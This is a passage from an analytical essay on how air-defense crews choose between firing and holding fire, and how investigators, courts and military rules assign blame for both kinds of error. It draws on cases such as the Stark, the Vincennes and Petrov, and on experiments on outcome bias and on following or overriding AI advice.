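So far *F* and *M* have included only deaths. A crew that expects punishment has something else to lose. If it weighs the punishment for a false engagement as *f* and for a missed one as *m*, in the same units as the deaths, its threshold becomes

(*F* + *f*) / (*F* + *f* + *M* + *m*).

Suppose the crew in the example fears punishment for shooting down a friendly jet but expects none for missing an attack, and gives that punishment the same weight as five more deaths. Its firing threshold rises from 2.6 to 14 percent, just above the 13 percent chance that a warning is real, so it holds fire after every warning. The average toll rises from 8.5 deaths to 37.

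Fear of punishment for a missed attack lowers the firing threshold. If a warning meant a 13 percent chance of attack, that fear would have to weigh as much as about 2,000 deaths before the crew fired on a possible airliner. Much less fear is enough if the crew thinks the evidence is strong. A crew that put the chance of attack at 80 percent, rightly or wrongly, would hold fire at the original threshold of 89 percent. If its fear of blame for a missed attack weighed as much as 40 more deaths, the threshold would drop to 79 percent and it would fire.

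Punishing both errors equally also shifts the thresholds. If each carries a penalty that the crew weighs as heavily as 100 deaths, the threshold for the one-person jet rises to 42 percent and the threshold for the airliner falls to 74 percent. The crew becomes too slow to fire in the first case and too quick in the second. Only penalties proportional to the losses would leave the thresholds unchanged, so shooting down an airliner would have to carry a far heavier penalty than shooting down a fighter. Proportionate penalties would still give the crew more reason to look for better evidence, since every mistake would have worse consequences for them.

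Real crews may respond less precisely. Lynn and colleagues report that people in experiments do not easily adapt their thresholds when the payoffs change. A sailor with a minute to decide is unlikely to adjust his threshold by exactly the right amount in response to what happened to another ship's captain.

Military organizations can move a threshold more directly by changing the rules or the operating mode. The revised rules after the Stark and the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot batteries in 2003 each guarded against the most recent error but, other things being equal, made the opposite error more likely. This doesn't prove that the reaction to the Stark caused the Vincennes shootdown, especially since the Vincennes's crew also misread correct data.

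A policy meant only to make officers slower to fire may also make them slower to notice threats. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the Stark's initial briefing may have encouraged a general restraint that inhibited the crew from detecting and recognizing a threat, as well as from responding to one.

### Ways to reduce both errors

The trade-off applies when the quality of a crew's evidence is fixed. Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the warning in the example caught 99 percent of attacks and sounded on only 0.5 percent of harmless approaches, false engagements would drop from 6.6 to about 1.7 per 331 approaches, and missed attacks would drop from one in 20 to one in 100. About 38 percent of warnings would then signal real attacks, which is a large improvement but still far too low to justify firing on a possible airliner.

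Training and working methods can make as much difference as new sensors. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which more than 200 technicians at 17 bases inspected the same 149 pieces of metal for cracks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, average accuracy ranged from about 0.55 at the worst bases to 0.95 at the best, while technicians at the same base performed much alike. Swets and colleagues suggest studying how the best bases judged the images and teaching the others. The technicians also used different thresholds. Some raised almost no false alarms, and others reported cracks in nearly every sound piece. Missile crews may not vary as much, but the study is a good reason not to assume that equipment alone determines a crew's error rate.

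Crews can also gather more information before deciding whether to fire. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for doctors instead of one. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order a test in between. Hailing an aircraft is a test of this kind. Suppose half of the harmless pilots who set off the warning would answer or turn away, and no attacker would. If the crew fired only on those who did neither, false engagements would fall from 6.6 to 3.3 per 331 approaches, with no increase in missed attacks.

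The crew may learn very little from a second unanswered call, because a pilot who is not listening on the right frequency will miss both. The Iranian airliner's pilot probably was not listening on it. An attacker could also give a false answer. A test also takes time, so it helps only if the crew can still stop an attack afterward.

Getting the weapons ready while waiting, as the Coontz's crew did, eases the last problem. It shortens the time needed to fire, so the crew can wait longer, though it doesn't help them determine the contact's intentions. The threshold for launching chaff should be far lower than the threshold for firing a missile, because launching chaff by mistake does little harm.

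These measures can free a crew from the double bind if they identify the contact in time, but they help little if it is still ambiguous at the last moment the crew can fire. Commanders with better equipment may also accept more danger, for example by sending ships closer to shore, which would offset some of the gain.

### Costs other than lives

The example has clear answers because it counts only deaths, but commanders have other things to protect. Shooting down an Iraqi jet in 1987 could have damaged relations with a government that the United States was helping. Losing a cruiser or a Patriot battery can expose the people it was defending, which raises *M* well above the size of its crew.

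The rule also works in reverse, to show what a threshold implies about these losses. If a crew with 37 lives at risk will fire on a one-person jet only when it is 90 percent sure of an attack, it is treating a mistaken shootdown as equivalent to 333 deaths. That seems excessive if only the pilot's life is at stake, but perhaps not if the shootdown might start a war. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the weights are typically subjective and vary between doctors and between patients. A captain and an investigator can likewise agree on the probability of attack and still disagree about whether to fire. It would help if their superiors had stated rough weights beforehand, since a captain cannot work out the diplomatic damage from a mistake in under a minute.

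### Failures that no threshold explains

The theory assumes that a crew looks at the available evidence and treats similar contacts alike, but several of the crews did neither. Nobody on the Stark estimated the chance of an attack and decided it was too low. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that once the jet turned toward the ship, the officer in charge should have put the Phalanx in automatic, which carried some risk to friendly aircraft. But the radio call he put off carried almost no risk, and even a captain who would have fired only at 89 percent certainty had good reason to make it.

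On the Vincennes, the false report of a descent made the airliner look more threatening than the correct data did. A higher firing threshold might still have saved the airliner, but it would also have made the ship slower to fire on real attackers. Reading the altitude correctly would not have slowed the ship in this way. Similarly, the Gettysburg's crew could have briefed each new watch on the failing IFF without becoming any less ready to shoot down a missile.

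## Whether blame follows the choice or its result

Almost everything the public knows about these crews comes from inquiries into failures. A captain may keep his Phalanx in standby for months while foreign jets pass overhead, and if none of them attacks, nobody investigates the setting. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people do not usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. An inquiry can show what a crew did before a disaster, but rarely how many other crews did the same thing without harm.

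This selection problem makes it hard to say whether a punished crew was worse than its peers. Sharp found an unmanned console, a silenced alarm and overdue calibration on the Stark. If few other American ships in the Gulf had similar lapses, the Navy had good reason to single out the Stark's officers. If half of them did, the officers were typical and unlucky, and the Navy had a problem that disciplining one ship could not solve. The lapses were real in either case, but Sharp investigated only one ship, so his findings don't show how common they were. Even the crews known to have done better, on the Coontz and the Sides, are in the record mainly because a nearby ship failed.

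### Petrov and the USS Gravely

A few correct decisions have become famous. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, not to fire weapons. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines.

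In interviews after the story came out in the 1990s, Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. By the rule for firing in the previous section, he was right to report a false alarm even at those odds. Retaliation would not have saved the people the incoming missiles were about to kill, and it would have started a nuclear war if the alarm was false.

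Petrov said that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping up his log during the alert. He believed that rewarding him would have meant blaming the people responsible for the faulty system. Most of this rests on his own recollection. If it is accurate, the good result did not fully protect him from blame, but it left his superiors with only his paperwork to criticize, a lapse they would hardly have cared about if he had been wrong.

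The American destroyer USS Gravely had a narrower escape in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. US officials told CNN that the ship shot down a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile with its Phalanx gun after the missile came within about a mile. At Mach 0.9, a missile covers a mile in about five seconds.

If the gun had missed, investigators would have asked why the ship's longer-range defenses had not stopped the missile earlier and who had been watching which screen. They might have found a careless watch or a well-run one facing a difficult target. Because the gun hit, US Central Command issued a short statement reporting no injuries or damage. The interception shows that a last-moment automated defense can work in combat, but it is weak evidence of how well the crew had prepared, because a badly prepared crew can also be lucky.

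### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. To test for it, Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students read one version in which the man recovered and another in which he died, and rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when he recovered and −0.05 when he died.

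The students knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. The seven who said no still showed the bias, and so did the four who believed they had ignored the result. A board of inquiry that sincerely promises to disregard the outcome may therefore still be influenced by it.

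In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 692 people recruited online and again found the bias. This time, different people judged the successes and the failures. In the original, many students had remembered their rating of the first version and repeated it for the second, which probably hid some of the effect.

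Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the choice between firing and holding fire, because the 40 students who judged the decision also learned how the other choice would have turned out. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of winning $300. The gamble was worth $240 on average, and a fair roulette wheel decided it, so there was no hidden information for him to miss. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave him an average of 7.5 for gambling and winning, and −6.5 for gambling and losing. If he took the $200, the average was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

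Air defense crews face the same kind of comparison after a failure. Everyone can then see that it would have been better to fire at the missile that hit the ship, or to hold fire on the airliner that the crew shot down, but the crew had to choose without knowing the outcome.

Results determine only part of the judgment, though. In a further experiment, 41 students read about a woman with a 5 percent chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20 percent. An available X-ray detected 80 percent of cancers but also gave a positive result for 20 percent of women without cancer, so even a positive result would have raised her chance to only about 17 percent. By the agreed rule, the X-ray was not worth its cost and risk, although the students read that the physician would have treated her after a positive result.

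| | She had cancer | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician ordered the X-ray, which was negative | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Physician did not order it | −9.3 | −1.0 |

The physician's choice changed the average rating by 18 to 20 points, and the result changed it by only 6 to 8. The students were judging the choice, but they judged it badly, because they gave the physician credit for a test the physician should not have ordered. Investigators might likewise blame a crew less because it made an extra radio call, even if no answer should have changed the crew's decision.

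Investigators must also guard against hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Baron and Hershey avoided this bias in their experiments by telling the students the probabilities. A board of inquiry has to estimate the probability that a contact was hostile from logs and testimony, when it already knows whether the contact was hostile, so its errors could be larger than the students'.

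A bad result is sometimes reasonable evidence of a careless choice. Suppose one crew in ten is careless, and that a careless crew shoots down a friendly aircraft in one of every 100 ambiguous encounters, while a careful crew does so in one of every 1,000. After a shootdown, the chance that the crew was careless rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. They also accept that harsher punishment for worse consequences can make sense, partly because severe harm is a clue to negligence. But an investigator with radar tapes, logs and witnesses has much better evidence of carelessness than the number of dead, and should give the result less weight.

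### Following a machine and overriding it

Experiments have tested whether observers blame a person who overrides a computer as much as a person who follows one when both cause the same harm. Most of these experiments concern doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a sample of American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating implying less blame.

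In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with physicians at four German university hospitals. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to a jury. The 2020 average ratings in the table come from Tobia and colleagues, and the rest come from Tacconelli and colleagues.

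| AI advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | Slightly over 6 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

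All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the three later groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, and the Americans in 2020 somewhat preferred accepting it.

The first comparison exaggerates the penalty for overriding the machine. A physician who rejected standard advice also gave an unusual dose, so participants may have been objecting to the dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is fairer. In 2020, Americans rated a physician who gave the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose. Disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points, even though the treatment and the harm were identical. The difference was also 1.22 points for physicians who gave the unusual dose.

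By 2023, the same comparison among Americans showed a difference of only 0.42 points for either dose. Among German adults, the difference was 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. People may have become less impressed by AI since the earlier study, although the later study also worded its question differently. Overriding a machine still drew more blame, but the extra blame may now be fairly small when the machine only advises on treatment.

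People seem to blame an operator more for missing something when the machine detected it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient over 56 percent of the time when the case mentioned no AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

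Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right. Telling jurors about its error rates made them more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Error rates could also matter when a crew disregards a warning. If a missile had hit the Stark after its operator disregarded an alarm, investigators who knew how often the system gave false alarms would probably have judged the operator less harshly.

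Overriding looks even worse in decisions to fire. A patient may be harmed by either dose, but when a contact must be either a threat or harmless, and the crew does the opposite of what the machine recommends, one of them has to be wrong. If an override ends in disaster because the crew misjudged the contact, investigators will have a correct warning on record. A crew that follows the machine into disaster can at least say that the machine was wrong too. Even when the harm is equal, then, the evidence against the crew that overrode will usually look stronger to investigators.

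An operator may take less blame for following the machine than for overriding it, and still take more than the manufacturer in either case. This is consistent with *Moral Crumple Zones*, in which Elish argues that blame falls on the operator even when the machine fails. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the resulting double bind in medicine, where clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice and for disregarding available information if they reject correct advice.

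### Experiments with military decisions

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) is the closest study of blame for a military decision. In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching risked a child's life, and canceling risked a terrorist attack. More than 80 percent of the participants who were willing to judge a machine morally thought the agent, human or artificial, should launch.

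Participants blamed the human pilot more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was weaker or absent for the artificial agents. The researchers suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, so launching seemed like his duty and canceling seemed like a personal decision. This resembles the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew followed its rules and training and both governments excused the crew. But the pilot was not overriding a computer's advice, and nobody in the story had misidentified a target, so the result is better evidence of how people judge someone who disobeys an approved plan than of how they judge someone who disbelieves a machine.

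*How Humans Judge Machines*, which draws on dozens of experiments with Americans, finds that people judged a machine's actions mainly by the harm they caused, but judged a person's by both harm and intention. Good intentions probably help a crew less than this suggests, because hardly anyone accuses a crew of meaning to shoot down an airliner or let a missile through. If a Phalanx in automatic mode shot down a friendly jet, people might see that as the gun's action and blame it for the harm, or they might blame the captain for choosing the mode.

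Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission to test how readily a crew would override a machine. Participants saw eight aerial pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for about two thirds of a second, and then had to recall how one had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

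In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people changed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. The robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

Deferring to the robot was less foolish than it sounds, because participants did not know it was guessing and received no feedback that could have revealed this. Those who changed their minds had initially been only about 49 percent confident. The experiment measured reliance, not blame. But if people already defer to a machine this easily when they are unsure, expecting extra blame for overriding it would make them defer even more.

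The real cases only partly match the experiments. The Patriot crews followed a computer that was wrong and were not punished, as the experiments would suggest. The Hanit's electronics officer switched off a defense that might have saved the ship, and received the heaviest restriction on his career. But the Pentagon punished no one after the Vincennes's crew contradicted correct data on their own displays and killed 290 people.

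Punishment also did not match the number of deaths. The Navy ended two careers over the 37 deaths on the Stark, and its investigators condemned the Gettysburg captain's decision even though both aviators survived. Who the victims were, what the government wanted to admit and how ready the ship had been could all have mattered more than the result. The cases are too few and too different to separate these influences.

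### Evidence of a careful process

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up to the radiology experiment, tested 282 mock jurors and changed only how the radiologist worked, keeping the final decision and the harm the same. An AI system correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's finding. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

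According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent of the jurors faulted the radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent for the one who had read it twice. Both made the same mistake, so blame does not depend only on the result. The more careful procedure reduced blame considerably but did not eliminate it.

This suggests that a crew that can prove it reasoned carefully would probably be blamed less than one that guessed, at least by people like these jurors. But the crew would need evidence of its reasoning. The story the jurors read included the radiologist's two readings, while Rogers and his adviser left no record of what they had looked at on their consoles.

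Jurors may also reward a procedure that merely looks careful, as Baron and Hershey's students did with the needless X-ray. An independent first reading is useful, however, because a person who has seen the machine's answer may find it hard to judge the evidence separately. If a crew has several minutes, one sailor could assess the contact before seeing the label someone else had given it. Forty seconds is too short for this, and investigators should not blame a crew with so little time for omitting the step.

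### How far mock jurors resemble military investigators

The participants in these studies read a short story alone and answered within minutes, without hearing witnesses or arguing with one another. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors would hear opposing experts. A military board spends weeks or months on one case, can question everyone involved, and knows how the equipment works. A third of the people who completed Tobia and colleagues' survey also failed its comprehension checks, though including them did not change the main result.

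Experts may also penalize people for overriding a machine. The German physicians rated rejecting standard advice 0.72 points less reasonable than accepting it, almost exactly the gap among Americans in 2023. They rated their fictional colleague more generously than laypeople did in every version. Naval officers judging another officer might be similarly lenient, because they can imagine themselves at the same console. But the physicians were volunteers and by far the smallest group, and Admiral Sharp's report on the Stark shows that officers can also be severe.

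A board also faces pressures that no experiment reproduced. It belongs to the service that bought the weapon, trained the crew and wrote the rules. It may want to protect the reputation of a system or a senior officer, or to make an example of a captain so that others take more care. Foreign governments and bereaved families may be waiting for its findings. Any of these pressures could strengthen or outweigh outcome bias.

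The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to which way a board is likely to err, especially on outcome bias, which appears even among people who reject it in principle. They do not show how large the error would be. The evidence on overriding machines is a weaker guide to military boards, because it comes mostly from cancer treatment and brain scans, and the size of the effect varied widely between studies.

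### Whether accountability makes people check

The best argument for blaming crews is that people may take more care over decisions they expect to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with a simulated flight task. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction, so participants could make errors of omission or commission. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than participants who were not held accountable for anything.

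Blame is useful if it leads crews to check more carefully, since better checking can reduce failures from both over-trust and under-trust. The danger is that fear of punishment will only make a crew quicker or slower to fire.

Professionals may respond differently. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. They may have felt accountable because they were more careful people, so the comparison does not prove that this feeling caused the checking. A warship's captain already knows that he answers for everything on board, so another warning may do little to change how he performs.

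Neither experiment tested punishment for a bad result. Participants in the first knew beforehand what they would have to account for, and could improve it by checking. Reprimanding a captain after a disaster can influence only later crews, and its effect depends on what they think he was punished for. If later crews conclude from the Gettysburg case that they must brief every new watch on IFF failures, they will have better evidence for their next decision. But they may wait longer before firing on a missile if they conclude only that firing on a friendly jet ends careers. The Navy has made the first lesson harder to learn by keeping its penalties secret.

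## Rules and proposals for judging the decision to fire or hold

An American captain whose ship shoots down a friendly aircraft, or lets a missile through, has to satisfy several standards at once, and an excuse that works under one may not work under another. Navy regulations make him answerable for everything on board, and military criminal law forbids him to neglect his duties. He also has to defend the ship and avoid attacking civilians.

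### Responsibility for the ship and dereliction of duty

US Navy Regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for his command as "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved him of it. He can delegate tasks but not the responsibility. A similar Army rule holds commanders responsible for whatever their units do or fail to do.

This rule settles who must answer for a failure, but not whether that person was at fault. In practice, it mainly affects whether a captain keeps his job. The Navy can remove a captain because his superiors have lost confidence in him, without proving an offense, so he may lose his command even if he has a good defense to a criminal charge.

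Dereliction of duty is an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal law. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, that he knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that he failed to perform it. The failure must be willful or result from neglect or "culpable inefficiency", meaning inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. The Manual for Courts-Martial exempts people who fail through inability, such as a recruit who cannot qualify with a rifle despite trying hard in training. This exemption would not cover the people who assigned an inexperienced coordinator on the Vincennes, but it might well cover the coordinator himself, who kept pressing the wrong button.

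The manual also sets a higher maximum penalty when a dereliction results in death or grievous injury. Careful conduct is not an offense even if the result is bad, but a bad result can make the punishment for careless conduct much heavier. The law itself therefore makes the result relevant to punishment, apart from any outcome bias in the people judging.

### The duty to defend and the duty to identify

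The standing rules of engagement for US forces give a unit commander the right and the obligation to defend his unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so he can be at fault for holding fire. The law of war also obliges him to distinguish military targets from civilians. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) describes a potential conflict between the two duties, especially when a force is neither fully at peace nor at war.

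In principle the duties are compatible, because hostile intent depends on what an aircraft is doing, not on who owns it. A captain who reasonably concludes that an unidentified aircraft is about to attack may fire without identifying it. But harmless aircraft can show the same signs, as Flight 655 did.

The captain then needs to know what to assume when in doubt, and his instructions may conflict. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. But crews had to presume the opposite under the 1988 directive on aircraft coming out of Iran and under the "Air Warning Red" order that Eyer describes from the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

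Montgomery illustrates the opposite danger with a fictional American destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission to fire because an accidental launch could start a conflict with China. When the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. With so little time to respond, the mode the captain chose largely determines which duty he will fail if he is wrong about the threat.

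Montgomery argues that greater trust in machines could serve both duties, citing the Vincennes, whose Aegis system measured the airliner's altitude correctly. The argument holds only where the machine distinguishes targets better than the crew. Greater trust would not have helped the Patriot crew whose computer labeled a bomber a missile.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Someone who fires on the wrong target or ignores the right one has often made a mistake of fact. Courts-martial accept such a mistake as a defense if the accused would have been innocent had his belief been true. An honest mistake is generally enough if the offense requires intent or knowledge of a particular fact, but the mistake must also be reasonable if the offense requires only negligence. A captain charged with negligent homicide for shooting down an airliner would therefore have to show that a reasonable captain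 could have mistaken it for a fighter.

No court-martial tried the captain of the Vincennes or the Stark. The table shows how the standards would probably have applied.

| Standard | Vincennes, a false engagement | Stark, a missed engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's responsibility | Rogers answered for his team's reports, but his superiors left him in command | Brindel answered for a watch he was not standing, and lost his command |
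| Dereliction of duty | Hard to prove against Rogers; easier against the adviser who did not check the altitude | Strong evidence: an unmanned console, unreported faults and a delayed radio call |
| Duty of self-defense | Met, if Rogers reasonably believed an attack was imminent | Not met, because the crew neither fired nor prepared in time |
| Duty to identify the target | Attempted by radio and IFF, but the crew misread its own data | Mostly neglected: the crew knew the jet was Iraqi but did not ask its intentions until too late |
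| Mistake of fact | Honest, and reasonable if a captain may rely on his team | Honest, but no excuse for delaying a call that the rules required |

The Stark's officers were easier to punish because they had neglected simple, written duties. Calling a potentially hostile aircraft takes no special judgment, and the duty applies whether or not the crew expects an attack. Reading an altitude correctly during a gunfight takes skill, so negligence is harder to prove when someone gets it wrong. A crew that fires by mistake is not always harder to punish, however, because it may also have neglected routine duties beforehand, as the Gettysburg's crew did with its IFF faults.

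### Automation bias and criminal responsibility

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a hypothetical in which the Patriot crew of 2003 shot down a civilian aircraft instead of the Tornado. Automation bias matters because it affects what the operator knew, and crimes differ in how much knowledge they require, but it is not a separate defense.

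At the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends to target civilians. An operator does not have that intention if he believes a computer that has mislabeled civilians as a military target. His mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating willful blindness to contrary information as knowledge, but according to Coco, the court has not endorsed this in any case.

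The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader standard that included recklessness, which means accepting a risk one has foreseen. Under that standard, an operator who suspected the computer was wrong and fired anyway could be guilty, but one who never doubted it could not. A negligence standard could also cover the second operator, if trusting the computer fell far enough short of the care a reasonable person would take.

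Under the first two standards, an operator who trusts the machine completely is safer from conviction than one who has doubts, because doubts are evidence that he foresaw the risk. A negligence standard removes much of this advantage. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider either negligence or liability without proof of fault, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He thinks this could encourage operators to take more care.

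Convicting the commander is also hard. Under the usual view of command responsibility, a superior is liable for crimes that human subordinates commit. A machine does not count as a subordinate, and if the operator lacked the required state of mind, the commander may have had no crime to prevent.

War crimes law hardly covers the other failures in these cases. A crew that lets a missile hit its own ship has not attacked a protected person, and the law on attacking civilians does not apply to mistakenly shooting down an allied military jet. National military law has to deal with both. A crew worried only about an international court would have a reason to hold fire, but it could face a court-martial at home for failing to defend its ship.

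### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These duties apply to a captain who orders automatic mode as well as to the sailor at the console.

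The directive does not give a captain a precise way to check his choice beforehand. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for a policy covering many weapons, but it lets a board decide after a failure that the captain exercised too little judgment.

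The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also concentrates on one kind of error. Its opening states the aim of reducing failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A captain who leaves a working gun in standby has caused no unintended engagement, so any case against him would depend mainly on his duty of self-defense.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no revised directive appears to have been made public by early October. The memorandum says commanders remain accountable, but in a passage about Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not the decision to fire.

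The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine may also affect what superiors expect of crews. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present, a human initiates the action, according to the document. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, as Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports. If air defense moved in the same direction, more crews would be supervising systems that fire unless vetoed, so hesitation would more often result in a shot.

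In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation. The memorandum covers approvals for equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged, but it holds officials accountable for refusals, which few rules on weapons do.

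### Judging by what was known at the time

The oldest proposal is to judge a commander by the situation as it appeared to him. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. They did not follow in the way he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary, though it convicted him of other crimes. Lawyers now call this standard the Rendulic rule.

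Applied to air defense, the rule would excuse a crew that fires on a friendly aircraft, or holds fire on an attacker, after drawing a fair conclusion from the available evidence. It would still allow punishment for a wild conclusion or a decision made in bad faith.

Critics can object that such a rule rewards a captain whose team tells him little, a problem that also arose over Hodges. Most negligence standards avoid this by also considering what he should have known. Under that standard, a board would excuse Rogers only if relying on his adviser was reasonable, and it could still fault Brindel for not knowing his own ship's readiness. This preserves command accountability but again exposes the board's judgment to hindsight bias.

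One remedy would be to have experienced officers judge the record up to the moment of decision without learning what the contact was. They would need to see other encounters too, including ones that ended well, or they would guess that every file came from a disaster. The panel could say whether other officers would have made the same choice, but it could not judge years of neglected maintenance. Its members would probably recognize a famous case.

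### Recording the settings and accepted errors

A commander could also write down in advance which mode the crew should use, how certain it must be before firing, and what error rates he accepts. After a failure, investigators would compare the crew's conduct with what the commander wrote. They could excuse a mistaken shot at a contact that met the criteria, or a decision to hold fire on one that did not. They could still punish a commander who set unreasonable criteria, or a crew that departed from reasonable criteria without a good reason.

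Such a record would have helped on the Stark, where the Phalanx was not in the mode that Brindel said the crew normally used. A signed order for manual mode would have shown that the watch had departed from his instructions, but it would not have excused his failure to report the broken equipment.

A recorded error rate would also help investigators interpret a single failure. Suppose a commander accepts one mistaken shot per 1,000 friendly contacts, and his ship meets 200 of them during a deployment. A crew that exactly meets this standard has about an 18 percent chance of firing at least one mistaken shot, so one such shot is weak evidence that the crew was worse than the standard. Two would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least two is about 1.7 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which would be wrong for the Gettysburg's two shots, since the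 same false belief lay behind both.

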